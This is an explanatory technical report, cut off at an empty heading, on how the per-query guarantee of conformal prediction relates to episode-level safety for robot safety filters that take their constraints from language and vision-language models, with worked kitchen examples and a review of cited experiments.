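# From the error rate of one query to the safety of a whole robot task: conformal coverage and barrier-based safety filters

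## What one query guarantees and what a safe episode requires

A safety filter is software that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. It checks the commanded motion against safety constraints and changes it as little as possible to satisfy them. Over the past two decades, engineers have developed these filters mostly for geometric constraints that they could write down in advance, such as keeping the robot out of walls and its arm from folding into itself. In a home, many important constraints depend on more than geometry. For example, whether a robot's hand may pass over a laptop depends on what the hand is holding. Researchers have therefore begun to use learned models, mostly language models and vision-language models, to supply the constraints while the robot works.

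Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of candidate answers and bounds the probability that the set leaves out the true one. The bound requires no assumptions about the model's inner workings, which makes the method attractive for robots that depend on large neural networks. But the bound applies to a single query, and a robot tidying a kitchen may query its model dozens of times. A safety guarantee for the whole task must bound the probability that the robot does something dangerous at any point, which requires further assumptions, more data, or both.

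### A cup of water in a kitchen

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a complete system of this kind and ran it on a robot arm in a real kitchen. Depth cameras photograph the scene, a segmentation model separates the images into objects, and the software combines the views into a three-dimensional map that gives each object a label and a point cloud. The software then prompts a large language model with a description of the scene, the object in the robot's hand, and an object from the map. For a cup of water and a laptop, the model outputs three constraints: the cup must not go above the laptop, the arm should be cautious near it, and the hand must not rotate freely. If the robot is holding a dry sponge instead, the arm may pass over the laptop. To turn "above the laptop" into a region of space, the software extends the laptop's point cloud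 upwards and fits smooth closed surfaces around it. The safety filter corrects the robot's commands to keep the hand out of that region.

Later systems have a similar structure. In *VLSA* (2025), a vision-language model identifies the objects that may obstruct a motion, and a filter layer keeps the robot at a distance from them. In *From Words to Safety* (2025), a language module converts a person's free-form instruction into constraints from a list of templates, and a perception module then locates the objects in three dimensions.

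The constraint extractor is the learned component that reads camera images or text and returns the constraints. A query is one call to the extractor, and an episode is one attempt at a task, from start to stop. A query is a miss if its answer does not contain the true constraint. In the kitchen example, a miss is an answer that omits the laptop. The filter then has no constraint to enforce around the laptop, and the robot may well carry the cup over the keyboard if that is the straight path to the sink.

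### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Suppose the constraint extractor gives every object in view a confidence between 0 and 1 that a cup of water must not pass above it. If an engineer listed every object with a confidence over 0.5, nobody would know how often the list omitted the laptop. Split conformal prediction chooses the cut-off from data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a procedure that applies to the kitchen as follows.

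The engineer first freezes the extractor, prompt included, and picks a nonconformity score, a number that is large when a candidate answer fits the model's output badly. One minus the confidence will do. (If a scene has several dangerous objects, the score can use the lowest confidence among them.) Next comes the calibration set: n queries for which a person has labelled the true constraint. The engineer computes the score of the true constraint in each, sorts the n scores, and takes as threshold q the k-th smallest, where

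k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the per-query miss rate that the user is willing to accept. The brackets mean rounding up. For a new image, the answer contains every object whose score is at most q.

With n = 19 labelled images and α = 0.1, k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. Suppose the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13, 0.14, 0.17, 0.19, 0.22, 0.26, 0.31, 0.35, 0.42, 0.51, 0.64 and 0.88. The eighteenth is 0.64, so the answer to a new query lists every object with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If the extractor gives the laptop 0.58, a telephone 0.41 and a chopping board 0.12, the filter must keep the cup out of the air above the laptop and the telephone. If the laptop had received only 0.30, the query would have been a miss.

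The guarantee rests on a short argument about ranks. Put the score of the new query's true constraint together with the 19 calibration scores, and suppose for the moment that no two are equal. If the new query comes from the same process as the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the ranks 1 to 20. It is at most the eighteenth smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 18 or lower. The chance of that is 18/20, or 90%. In general the coverage, meaning the probability that the answer contains the true constraint, is

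⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1),

which is never below 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can only raise it. The n + 1 in the formula is there because the new query takes part in the ranking. With 20 calibration images, a user who simply took the score that 90% of them do not exceed, the eighteenth, would get a coverage of 18/21, about 86%. The formula prescribes the nineteenth.

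This argument does not depend on the quality of the extractor. A poor model gets the same coverage as a good one by giving longer answers. As Angelopoulos and Bates point out, even scores that are pure noise yield random sets just large enough to reach the required coverage. This is a problem for a robot, because an answer that names everything on the counter never counts as a miss but may leave the arm no room to work.

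Small miss rates also require large calibration sets. If k exceeds n, the threshold is infinite and the answer contains every object. To avoid this, n must be at least (1 − α)/α, which is 9 labelled queries for a miss rate of 10%, 99 for 1%, and 999 for 0.1%. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) derive this bound in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey for robotics.

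The rank argument does need the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). They also require the calibration examples and the new one to remain exchangeable given whatever data went into building the score. This condition is easy to break in practice, for example by rewriting the prompt after looking at its errors on the calibration images.

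The assumption fits well when nineteen photographs come from separately chosen kitchens and a twentieth comes from a kitchen chosen in the same way, but it generally does not fit twenty successive photographs from one episode. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Robots That Ask For Help*, where a language model plans a robot's task in several steps. Because the inputs at different steps depend on each other, and the robot's actions at one step change the distribution of what it observes later, the researchers concluded that the standard procedure does not apply across the steps. They calibrated on whole sequences instead.

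### What the guarantee averages over

The 90% in the example is a marginal guarantee, meaning that it averages over the draws of both the new query and the calibration set. Coverage can therefore be below 90% for some kinds of query or for a particular calibration set, and both cases matter for safety.

Coverage is an average over new queries, so it can hide failures in a particular group. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, two groups make up 90% and 10% of the population. The prediction set always contains the truth in the large group and never does in the small one, and the coverage is still 90%. If the small group consists of kitchens in dim evening light, a robot that works in the evening misses the laptop every time. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at every possible input without further assumptions. When the inputs are continuous,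 a method that achieves this for all distributions must include any given candidate answer, however absurd, with probability at least 1 − α. For a few groups fixed in advance, it is easy to guarantee coverage within each group by computing a separate threshold for each, provided there are enough labelled images from every group.

The second average is over calibration sets. Testing a marginal guarantee requires a new calibration set for every trial, and Lindemann and colleagues did this for a simulated robot that finds two target locations with noisy sensors. They asked for 95% coverage and, over 500 trials, measured 96.3% with calibration sets of 100 examples, 94.7% with 500, and 95.7% with 1,000. On average, a larger calibration set does not increase coverage.

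But a manufacturer calibrates once and ships the robot with a single threshold. From then on the coverage is one fixed number, and it may lie above or below 1 − α. If the queries are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous, this number varies from one calibration set to another according to a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1:

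P(no miss in a new query, given the calibration set) ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), with l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋,

where the brackets now mean rounding down. Its mean is (n + 1 − l)/(n + 1), the marginal coverage again. The formula comes from ranks too. The coverage is the share of all possible queries whose scores fall below the threshold, and that share behaves like the k-th smallest of n random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

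With 19 images and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, so about 42% of calibration sets give a coverage below 90% and about 8% give one below 80%. A larger calibration set narrows this spread. Angelopoulos and Bates report that with 1,000 images, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

A user who wants a guarantee for the specific threshold the robot uses can calibrate more strictly. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration examples and lowered the nominal miss rate until the desired coverage held for 99% of calibration sets. For 90% coverage, this means using the 374th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 361st, which is enough for the marginal guarantee. The stricter guarantee also needs a stronger assumption than exchangeability, because the distribution of exchangeable calibration scores need not approach the true distribution as the set grows.

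### What the safety filter does with the answer

Coverage concerns the answer to a query. The theory of the filter that acts on the answer is usually deterministic, and its central object is the control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from a robot with state x (for instance its joint positions) and command u, which moves according to

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

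A smooth function h marks out the safe set: h(x) ≥ 0 where the robot is safe, h(x) < 0 where it is not. The safe set is forward invariant if every motion that starts inside it stays inside it. To achieve this, the filter limits how fast h may fall:

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −κ(h(x)).

The left side is the rate of change of h under the command u. The gain function κ is continuous and strictly increasing, with κ(0) = 0. (Control papers usually call it α, but this report uses κ to avoid confusion with the miss rate.) The inequality lets h fall quickly deep inside the safe set, only slowly near the boundary, and not at all on the boundary. Roughly, h is a control barrier function if some available command satisfies the inequality at every state. The exact definition requires that, at every state, the supremum of the left side over the available commands is at least the right side.

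At each control step the filter takes the controller's command u_nom and solves

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over the available commands u that satisfy the inequality.

Since the inequality is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve fast enough for real-time control. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) stresses that the design of the original controller does not matter.

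In the kitchen example, let h be the horizontal distance in metres between the cup and the column of air above the laptop, let the command set the cup's velocity directly, and let κ(h) = 2h per second. The cup may then approach at up to 0.6 metres per second from 30 centimetres away, but only 0.1 from 5 centimetres. The filter therefore leaves a command to approach at 0.4 metres per second unchanged at 30 centimetres and reduces it to 0.1 at 5 centimetres. The distance always stays at or above its starting value times e^(−2t), so it never reaches zero. The choice of κ determines how early the filter intervenes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats a discrete-time version with κ(h) = s·h, where s lies between 0 and 1. At s = 1 the filter intervenes only when the next step would leave the safe set, and it brakes earlier as s approaches 0.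 Forward invariance does not require κ to be linear, as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) notes of its own filter.

The safety theorem stated by Ames and colleagues requires that the function h be a control barrier function, that its gradient not vanish on the boundary of the safe set, and that the filtered command be Lipschitz continuous in the state, which rules out jumps. Under these conditions the safe set is forward invariant for the modelled robot. The theorem also offers some protection against noise and modelling errors, because a robot pushed slightly out of the set moves back towards it.

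The theorem applies only to the safe set that the filter is given. If the constraint extractor misses the laptop, that set includes the air above the keyboard, and the cup can cross it without contradicting the theorem.

### Four probabilities

Let an episode contain m queries, let M_j be the event that query j is a miss, and let h* be the barrier function for the true constraint. Four quantities are easy to confuse, the last of which is, strictly speaking, a frequency.

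| Quantity | Definition | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Miss in one query | P(M_j); the per-query miss rate α bounds it | One answer omits the laptop |
| Miss somewhere in an episode | P(M_1 or … or M_m); the episode miss rate δ bounds it | At least one of the m answers omits the laptop |
| Safety violation in an episode | P(h*(x(t)) < 0 at some time t) | The cup passes over the laptop |
| Long-run fraction of missed queries | Misses among the first N queries, divided by N, as N grows | The share of all answers, over months of use, that omit a constraint |

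Split conformal prediction bounds the probability that a single query misses. The probability of at least one miss in an episode is at least as large, and how much larger depends on the number of queries and on how their misses depend on one another. Simultaneous coverage means that no query in the episode misses.

The long-run fraction of misses does not show how the misses are distributed across episodes. Suppose that every episode has ten queries and that one query in ten is a miss. The misses may fill every tenth episode, with none in the others, or each episode may contain exactly one. The fraction is 10% in both cases, but the chance of a miss somewhere in an episode is 10% in the first and 100% in the second. For a robot with one fixed threshold and independent queries, the fraction settles at one minus the coverage of its particular calibration set, and that coverage follows the Beta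 distribution.

A safety violation is a physical event, so misses and violations can each occur without the other. A miss does no harm if the cup never goes near the laptop, or if the next query restores the constraint in time. The cup may also pass over the laptop even when the extractor answers every query correctly, because someone bumps the arm or no available command satisfies the inequality. Simultaneous coverage therefore implies safety only under extra conditions on the robot and the filter.

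Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, separate the first and third quantities within a single system. Their filter uses a learned function to estimate how safe a state is, and switches from the ordinary controller to a cautious one when a conformal lower bound on that estimate drops to zero or below. A lemma states that the bound is correct at any one time step with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the states encountered in use are exchangeable with the calibration states. They acknowledge that this condition may fail. The calibration states came from a controller that switched at different times than the finished one, so the finished system may visit different states. This is closed-loop shift, a change in the robot's observations caused by its own controller or filter. Their theorem about whole trajectories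 uses a second calibration instead of the lemma. They run the finished system from fresh starting states, record the smallest safety margin along each trajectory, and calibrate on those margins.

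## Sixty queries in one kitchen task

Suppose a robot takes two minutes to clear a kitchen table while holding a cup of water, and its software queries the constraint extractor every two seconds, for a total of m = 60 queries. A laptop stays open on the counter the whole time. The engineer has calibrated the extractor for a per-query miss rate of α = 0.01. For simplicity, assume each query misses the laptop with a probability of exactly 1%. The probability that at least one of the 60 answers omits the laptop is then between 1% and 60%, depending on how the misses are related.

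### The union bound and its two extremes

Let N be the number of misses in an episode. Its average over many episodes is 60 × 0.01 = 0.6, however the misses depend on one another, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Every episode with a miss has an N of at least 1, so the share of such episodes cannot exceed the average of N:

P(at least one miss) ≤ E[N] = mα = 0.6.

This is the union bound. It exceeds the probability that an episode contains a miss by the average number of misses beyond the first in each episode, so it is exact when no episode has more than one. For example, in 60% of episodes, low sun might flash off a tap into the camera once, during one of the 60 queries, each equally likely, and cause a miss only there. Each query then misses with probability 0.6/60 = 1%, as required, and 60% of episodes contain a miss.

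At the other extreme, one kitchen in a hundred might have a laptop in a wooden case, which the extractor mistakes for a chopping board from every angle. All 60 queries miss in that kitchen and none miss in the others. Each query still misses with probability 1%, but only 1% of episodes contain a miss. That share cannot be lower, because the first query alone misses in 1% of episodes.

If the misses are independent, the probability that all 60 answers are correct is 0.99^60 = 0.547, so 45.3% of episodes contain at least one miss.

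An engineer cannot distinguish these cases using a calibration set with one image from each of many kitchens, because the chance of a miss in a single image is 1% in all of them. If some episodes follow the first pattern and the rest follow the second, the chance of at least one miss in an episode can be anywhere between 1% and 60%, depending on the mix. To narrow the range, the engineer needs either several labelled queries from the same episode or an assumption about how misses depend on one another.

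### Why misses come in runs

Two queries made two seconds apart share nearly everything that could cause an error. The laptop is the same, the camera has barely moved, the light has not changed, and the software sends the same prompt to the same model. If the half-closed lid looks like a tray in one image, it probably will in the next.

Engineers who build trackers for automated vehicles met this problem before robots had language models. A tracker combines detections from successive sensor readings to record where each object is, and the standard theory treats missed detections as independent over time. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, reject that assumption for frequent readings from a learned detector, because features of the object and its surroundings largely determine whether the detector finds it. In one of their examples,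 the detector missed a car that had been tracked for some time, then found it again after three steps. The car was probably missed because it was far away and its black paint absorbed the laser light. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 5%, the tracker would calculate a probability of 0.11 that the car still existed after the third miss. Motro and Ghosh instead gave each object a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", that changes only occasionally. With the same long-run miss rate, the probability was 0.875.

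Safety engineers also have to relate single errors to sequences of errors. *The missing link* (2021) sets out a safety argument for the perception software of automated cars. It notes that the hazard usually comes from a sequence of errors, while the software makes errors one frame at a time. The argument therefore needs an explicit formula that bounds the probability of the sequence using single-frame probabilities. The formula may differ between driving conditions because rain, for example, can disturb many frames in a row.

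Adding a second model as a cross-check does not necessarily make errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models give the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantial overall, and higher for models that share a developer or a base architecture. It reached 97% for one vision-language model and a related text-only model. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. There is even less reason to expect independent mistakes when a robot puts the same question to one model 60 times.

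### A two-state model of runs

The simplest model with runs is a Markov chain with two states, in which the chance of a miss depends only on whether the previous query was a miss. It has two parameters, the miss rate α and the mean length L of a run of misses. If a run ends at each query with probability 1/L, its mean length is L. Let p be the probability that a correct answer is followed by a miss. For the miss rate to stay constant over the episode, runs must start as often as they end:

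(1 − α)p = α/L, so p = α/((1 − α)L).

An episode without a miss needs a correct first answer and then m − 1 queries at which no run starts:

P(no miss) = (1 − α)(1 − α/((1 − α)L))^(m−1).

For L = 5, p is 0.00202 and P(no miss) = 0.99 × 0.99798^59 = 0.879, so about 12% of episodes contain a miss. For L = 10, about 7% do. Independent misses correspond to L = 1/(1 − α), or about 1.01, which is slightly above 1 because independent misses sometimes occur in a row by chance.

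| How the misses depend on one another | Episodes with at least one miss | Average number of misses in such an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one per episode | 60% | 1 |
| Independent | 45.3% | 1.3 |
| Runs with mean length 5 | 12.1% | 4.9 |
| Runs with mean length 10 | 6.7% | 8.9 |
| All 60 or none | 1% | 60 |

The product of the last two columns is 0.6 in every row, which is the average number of misses per episode. Longer runs concentrate the same misses in fewer episodes, which lowers the episode miss rate, but each run leaves the laptop unprotected for longer. In experiments with an automated car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of detection gaps affected collisions much more than the detection rate did. A user therefore needs to know both α and L.

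Accounting for run length also keeps the estimated risk from rising much just because the robot makes queries more often. Suppose the engineer doubles the query rate to one per second, so that m = 120. The union bound rises to 120%, which is uninformative, and the figure for independent misses rises to 70%. But if the laptop is hard to recognise for twenty seconds at a time, a run that used to contain 10 queries now contains 20. The Markov formula with m = 120 and L = 20 gives 6.8%, almost the same as before.

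Real misses need not follow a Markov chain, but a similar bound holds without one. An episode contains a miss only if its first query is a miss or a run starts later. At any given query a run starts with probability α/L, since each run accounts for L misses on average. Applying the union bound to the starts of runs, instead of to the misses, gives

P(at least one miss) ≤ α + (m − 1)α/L,

which is 12.8% for L = 5 and 6.9% for L = 10. The only further assumption is that the probabilities of a miss and of a new run do not change during the episode.

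This bound can still be far too high when kitchens differ from one another. Suppose the extractor misses half of all queries, independently, in 2% of kitchens and never misses in the rest. The per-query miss rate is 1% and the mean run length is only 2, so the Markov formula gives a 27% chance of at least one miss per episode. The true figure is 2%, because misses occur only in the bad kitchens. The Markov chain cannot represent this because each answer in it depends only on the previous one, while a bad kitchen stays bad for the whole episode.

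### The extremal index

Statisticians who study floods and stock-market crashes have a standard number for this kind of clustering. Consider a stationary sequence, meaning one whose joint probabilities do not change over time, and let F(u) be the probability that a single value is at most u. For many such sequences, the largest of n values satisfies

P(largest value ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(nθ)

when u is high. The exponent θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the extremal index. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, trace the idea to several early authors and its precise definition to the statistician Leadbetter. In their account θ is the reciprocal of the average number of values above u in a cluster of extremes.

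In the kitchen task, the values are the nonconformity scores of the true constraint, and u is the conformal threshold q. A query is a miss when its score exceeds q, which happens for 1% of queries, so F(q) = 0.99. The episode has no miss when the largest of its 60 scores is at most q. In the two-state chain, a miss is the last of its run with probability 1/L, and for rare misses θ = 1/L. With L = 5, the 60 queries behave like 60/5 = 12 independent ones, and the formula gives 1 − 0.99^12 = 11.4%. The exact figure was 12.1%. Most of the difference comes from runs already under way when the episode begins.

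Correlation between scores does not alone determine θ. Buriticá and colleagues analyze a case where each value equals a fixed fraction φ of the previous one plus fresh noise. With normally distributed noise, θ is 1 however strongly successive values correlate, so the clusters disappear as the threshold rises. If the noise instead follows Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which produces large values more often, θ is 1 − |φ|^4. For φ = 0.8, this is 0.59, or 1.7 extreme values per cluster. To find L, an engineer must therefore count runs of scores above the actual threshold q.

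The theory holds in the limit as the sequence grows longer and the threshold higher, so it is only an approximation for 60 queries and a miss rate of 1%. It also requires queries far apart to be nearly independent, and they are not if some kitchens have a higher miss rate throughout the task. θ is also not always the reciprocal of the mean cluster size. *Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index* (Abadi, Freitas and Freitas, 2018) constructs processes in which the two differ.

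### Sixty queries, one threshold

Even if the sixty images come from sixty independently chosen kitchens, their misses are dependent when the calibration set is treated as random. All sixty scores are compared with the same threshold q, which is computed from the calibration set. If q happens to be low, every query is more likely to miss.

Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, derived the exact form of this dependence. Once the calibration set is fixed, independent queries have independent misses with a common miss rate. Averaged over calibration sets, the ranks of the new scores follow a Pólya urn. The urn starts with n + 1 balls of different colours, one for each rank a new score can take among the n calibration scores. Each query corresponds to drawing a ball at random and returning it with another of the same colour, so ranks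 that have come up become more likely to come up again. The result holds for any exchangeable scores without ties, regardless of the extractor or the distribution of the images.

With n + 1 = 1,000 and α = 0.01, ten of the thousand colours count as misses. The first query misses with probability 10/1,000, or 1%. If it does, the second misses with probability 11/1,001, or about 1.1%. With n + 1 = 100, only one colour counts as a miss, and a first miss raises the probability of a second from 1% to 2/101, or almost 2%.

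The chance that all 60 queries are correct follows from the Beta distribution of the coverage. For a calibration set with coverage C it is C^60. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, gives a closed form for the joint distribution of the misses, from which the average of C^60 over calibration sets comes out as a product of m fractions, with l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ as before:

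(n + 1 − l)/(n + 1) × (n + 2 − l)/(n + 2) × … × (n + m − l)/(n + m).

For n + 1 = 1,000, the product is 0.557, so on average 44.3% of episodes contain a miss. For n + 1 = 100, nearly all the factors cancel and the product is 99/159 = 0.623, so on average 37.7% of episodes contain a miss.

Both figures are below the 45.3% for a known miss rate of 1%, and the smaller calibration set has the lower one. This doesn't make a small calibration set safer, because the average per-query miss rate is 1% in both cases and only its spread differs. An episode counts once however many misses it contains, so when a threshold misses far too often, many of its misses fall in episodes that already have one. The episode miss rate rises from 45% to 70% if the per-query rate goes from 1% to 2%, but drops from 45% to zero if the per-query rate goes to zero, so equal deviations up and down lower the average episode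 miss rate.

When a manufacturer ships a single threshold, its episode miss rate depends on its calibration set and can differ from the average. With 999 calibration examples, the middle 90% of calibration sets give episode miss rates between about 28% and 61%. With 99 examples, the range is about 3% to 84%, and one manufacturer in twenty has a miss rate above that range.

The union bound needs no correction for any of this. It adds the queries' marginal miss rates, each of which is at most 1% when averaged over draws of the calibration set.

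### Working back from a five per cent target

A user will normally start from the episode miss rate. Let the target be δ = 0.05. If nothing is known about the dependence, the union bound requires mα ≤ δ, so the per-query miss rate must be

α = 0.05/60 = 1/1,200.

Statisticians call this division a Bonferroni correction. The minimum calibration size, (1 − α)/α, is then 1,199 labelled queries. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) had too few calibration examples, 82, to report results at a miss rate of 1%, because 1/83 is greater than 0.01.

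Independence between queries would reduce the number of labels needed only slightly, from 1,199 to 1,140. With 1,199 examples, the threshold is the largest calibration score. If the 60 new queries and the n calibration queries are all independent draws from one distribution, the episode contains a miss exactly when the largest of all n + 60 scores comes from the new episode. That has probability 60/(n + 60), which equals 5% at n = 1,140. When the target probability of a miss per episode is small, the union bound is nearly exact under independence because few episodes would have more than one miss.

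Knowing that misses come in long runs would save many more calibration queries. With L = 10, the Markov formula reaches 5% at a per-query miss rate of about 0.74%, for which 135 calibration queries suffice. But establishing that L is 10 also takes data. At that miss rate only one episode in twenty contains a miss, so observing about twenty runs would take some 400 labelled episodes.

The alternative is to calibrate on whole episodes, scoring each by the worst score among its 60 queries. A new episode then has a miss exactly when its worst score exceeds the threshold. The rank argument applies to episodes as it did to single queries, and n ≥ (1 − δ)/δ gives a minimum of 19 episodes. The episodes must be exchangeable with one another, but the queries within an episode need not be.

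Nineteen episodes of 60 queries make 1,140 labels, almost as many as the 1,199 that the union bound needs. The two minimum counts always differ by m − 1, here 59. Both methods set the threshold at the largest score in the whole labelled collection. But the union bound requires queries that are exchangeable with each query of the new episode, which in the simplest design means one image from each of 1,199 kitchens. Whole-episode calibration needs every query from only 19 kitchens, so the engineer has to take the robot into far fewer homes.

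The engineer can also record complete episodes and label one randomly chosen query from each, much as Tabbara and colleagues drew one random state per trajectory in the first stage of their calibration. The guarantee then applies to a random query of the new episode, so it bounds the average miss rate over the 60 positions by 1/1,200. The sum in the union bound is 60 times that average, so the episode miss rate is still at most 5%, even if queries near the end of a task miss more often than those at the start. The argument works only if every episode has 60 queries. This method again requires 1,199 labels and 1,199 kitchens.

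Nineteen episodes are a minimum, and with so few, the coverage from any one calibration is uncertain. The realised episode coverage follows a Beta(19, 1) distribution, so the probability that it is below 90% is 0.9^19, or 13.5%. With the union bound and 1,199 independent queries, there is the same probability that the true per-query miss rate exceeds twice its target. According to Marques's table, the engineer needs 1,270 calibration examples to have a 90% probability of coverage within one percentage point of 95%, and in whole-episode calibration each example is an episode.

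### Why a few long recordings do not count as 1,199 queries

A robot's camera delivers many frames per second, so an engineer could collect 1,200 labelled frames in an afternoon, 240 from each of five kitchens. That is enough frames for α = 1/1,200, but the rank argument no longer applies because it requires the new query's score to be equally likely to take any rank among the others. Frames from one kitchen resemble each other more than they resemble frames from a sixth kitchen, so if the sixth is unusually hard, its scores may all rank at the top.

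*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) calculates the effect for the extreme case in which all frames from one source have the same score. Each independent source then counts as one example, however many frames it contributes. With five kitchens of 240 identical scores each, coverage follows a Beta(5, 1) distribution with a mean of 5/6. The per-query miss rate is therefore about 17%, 200 times the intended 1/1,200. If the scores in the new kitchen are identical too, its queries all miss or all succeed, so the episode miss rate is also about 17% instead of the promised 5%.

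Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) give a valid threshold for such data in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*. They assume that the groups are exchangeable and that the observations within each group are too, which for video means ignoring the order of the frames. Their method gives a weight of 1/(K + 1) to each of the K calibration groups and to one unseen group. It divides each calibration group's weight among the scores of that group's observations and assigns the unseen group's weight to an infinite score. The threshold is the 1 − α quantile of these weighted scores. With five kitchens, the infinite score has weight 1/6, so the threshold is infinite for every miss rate α below about 17%, however many frames there are from each kitchen. A finite threshold at α = 1/1,200 requires at least 1,199 kitchens.

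Even this applies to only one query in a new kitchen, not all 60. In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) study robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. They add that the steps within an episode need not be exchangeable even when the episodes are.

Clustered data do not always affect coverage visibly. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) calibrated a checker for passport photographs on 55 people, with a median of 14 to 15 pictures each. Coverage for non-compliant photographs was 92% both with at most three pictures per person and with a random subset of the same size, chosen without regard to who was in the pictures. This is consistent with the theory, since a miss rate of 8% requires only about a dozen independent groups and the study had 55.

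Time series are a second favourable case. *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) examines how much coverage split conformal prediction loses when the calibration data are the n most recent observations of the same series. In the paper's simulation, each error term shared part of its noise with the preceding t terms, and the loss appeared to grow in proportion to t/n. The paper then proves bounds of this kind for a broad class of stationary processes whose dependence fades with time. A long recording can therefore calibrate the next query in the same kitchen quite well. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) shows that dependence can still change how much coverage varies from one recording to another, and that when dependence fades very slowly, this variation may not follow a bell curve. Neither result covers a robot that enters a new kitchen,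 because a new series begins there, with a different laptop and different light.

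## A cup over a laptop: from a missed constraint to an unsafe motion

A bound on the episode miss rate covers only the constraint extractor's answers. Whether the cup ends up over the laptop also depends on the filter, the arm, and the geometry that the software derives from each answer. Brunke and colleagues built a kitchen robot with all of these parts, but their experiments tested some far more thoroughly than others.

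### What the kitchen experiments measured

The researchers first tested the language model on its own, using a benchmark of more than 50 constraints with known answers. When a single prompt asked for every constraint in a scene, the model found 78% of the true ones, and only 29% of the constraints it returned were correct. With a separate prompt for each pair of object and relationship, such as "laptop" and "above", it found 99% of the true constraints, and 60% of those it returned were correct. The robot uses the separate prompts, repeats the spatial ones several times and takes the majority answer. The software distinguishes 12 spatial relationships, so a counter with 17 objects, like one in the experiments, would need 204 judgements before the arm moves. The number of queries m can therefore be large even if the software reads the scene only once.

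A recovery rate of 99% carries no conformal guarantee that the per-query miss rate is at most 1%, because the researchers adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data. Those examples are therefore not exchangeable with examples from a new kitchen. Majority voting removes errors that vary from one reply to the next, but not errors that the model makes every time.

A person steered the real arm by remote control through three scenes, with its hand empty or holding a sponge, a cup of water, a lit candle or a knife. Each method ran on 40 trajectories. When the arm held the cup in the scene with the laptop, it violated some constraint in 59% of time steps without a filter, and in 42% with a filter that enforced only geometric constraints. With the semantic filter, there were no violations in any of the 40 trajectories. But the researchers counted violations against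 the constraints the system itself had generated. If the extractor had omitted the laptop, a pass over the keyboard would have counted as safe. The result is therefore evidence about the filter, but almost none about whether the extractor misses constraints.

The limit on tilting the cup is also weaker than the limit on its position. The researchers penalized rotation in the filter's objective instead of adding a hard constraint, so that the constraints would not rule out every command. This reduced the hand's median angular speed by 75%, but the cup can still tip if the other terms in the objective outweigh the penalty.

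### Filters for vision-language-action policies

Later work attached similar filters to vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. In *VLSA*, a vision-language model names the one object most likely to obstruct the task. A detector locates the object, depth cameras supply its point cloud, and the software fits an ellipsoid around those points. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand, and the barrier function measures the gap between the two. *VLSA* proves that the hand cannot hit the obstacle if the model has identified the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose the hand and the obstacle.

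In 1,600 simulated episodes, the filtered robot avoided collisions 77.9% of the time when its hand could only translate and 68.9% when it could also rotate, compared with 18.7% and 17.1% for the unfiltered policy. The researchers attribute the remaining collisions, which occurred in 22% to 31% of episodes, mainly to perception errors: the model picked the wrong object, the detector misplaced it, or the software trimmed too many points from its edges. These errors violate the theorem's assumptions, so the robot can collide even though the theorem is correct. Some of the other collisions involved parts of the arm that the filter does not cover.

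Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, removed the separate vision-language model, which is too slow to run at every control step. They found an attention head, a small component of the policy's own network, whose activity shows which object the hand is approaching. Their filter reads this activity 20 times a second, exempts that object and treats all the others as obstacles. If the reading is ambiguous, the filter exempts nothing. A tracker updates the objects' positions at every step. The robot stops if the optimisation has no solution.

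This helped most when obstacles moved. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the collision rate was 27%, compared with 71% for a filter that located one obstacle at the start and never updated that location. With static obstacles, the fixed filter had the lower collision rate in seven of eight settings, but the researchers had given it an advantage by supplying the obstacle's true outline from the simulator.

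Neither system provides a probability for the extractor's errors. Park and colleagues also describe their barrier inequality as a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate, because they relaxed the condition that would prove that the ellipsoids are separate.

### The composition inequality

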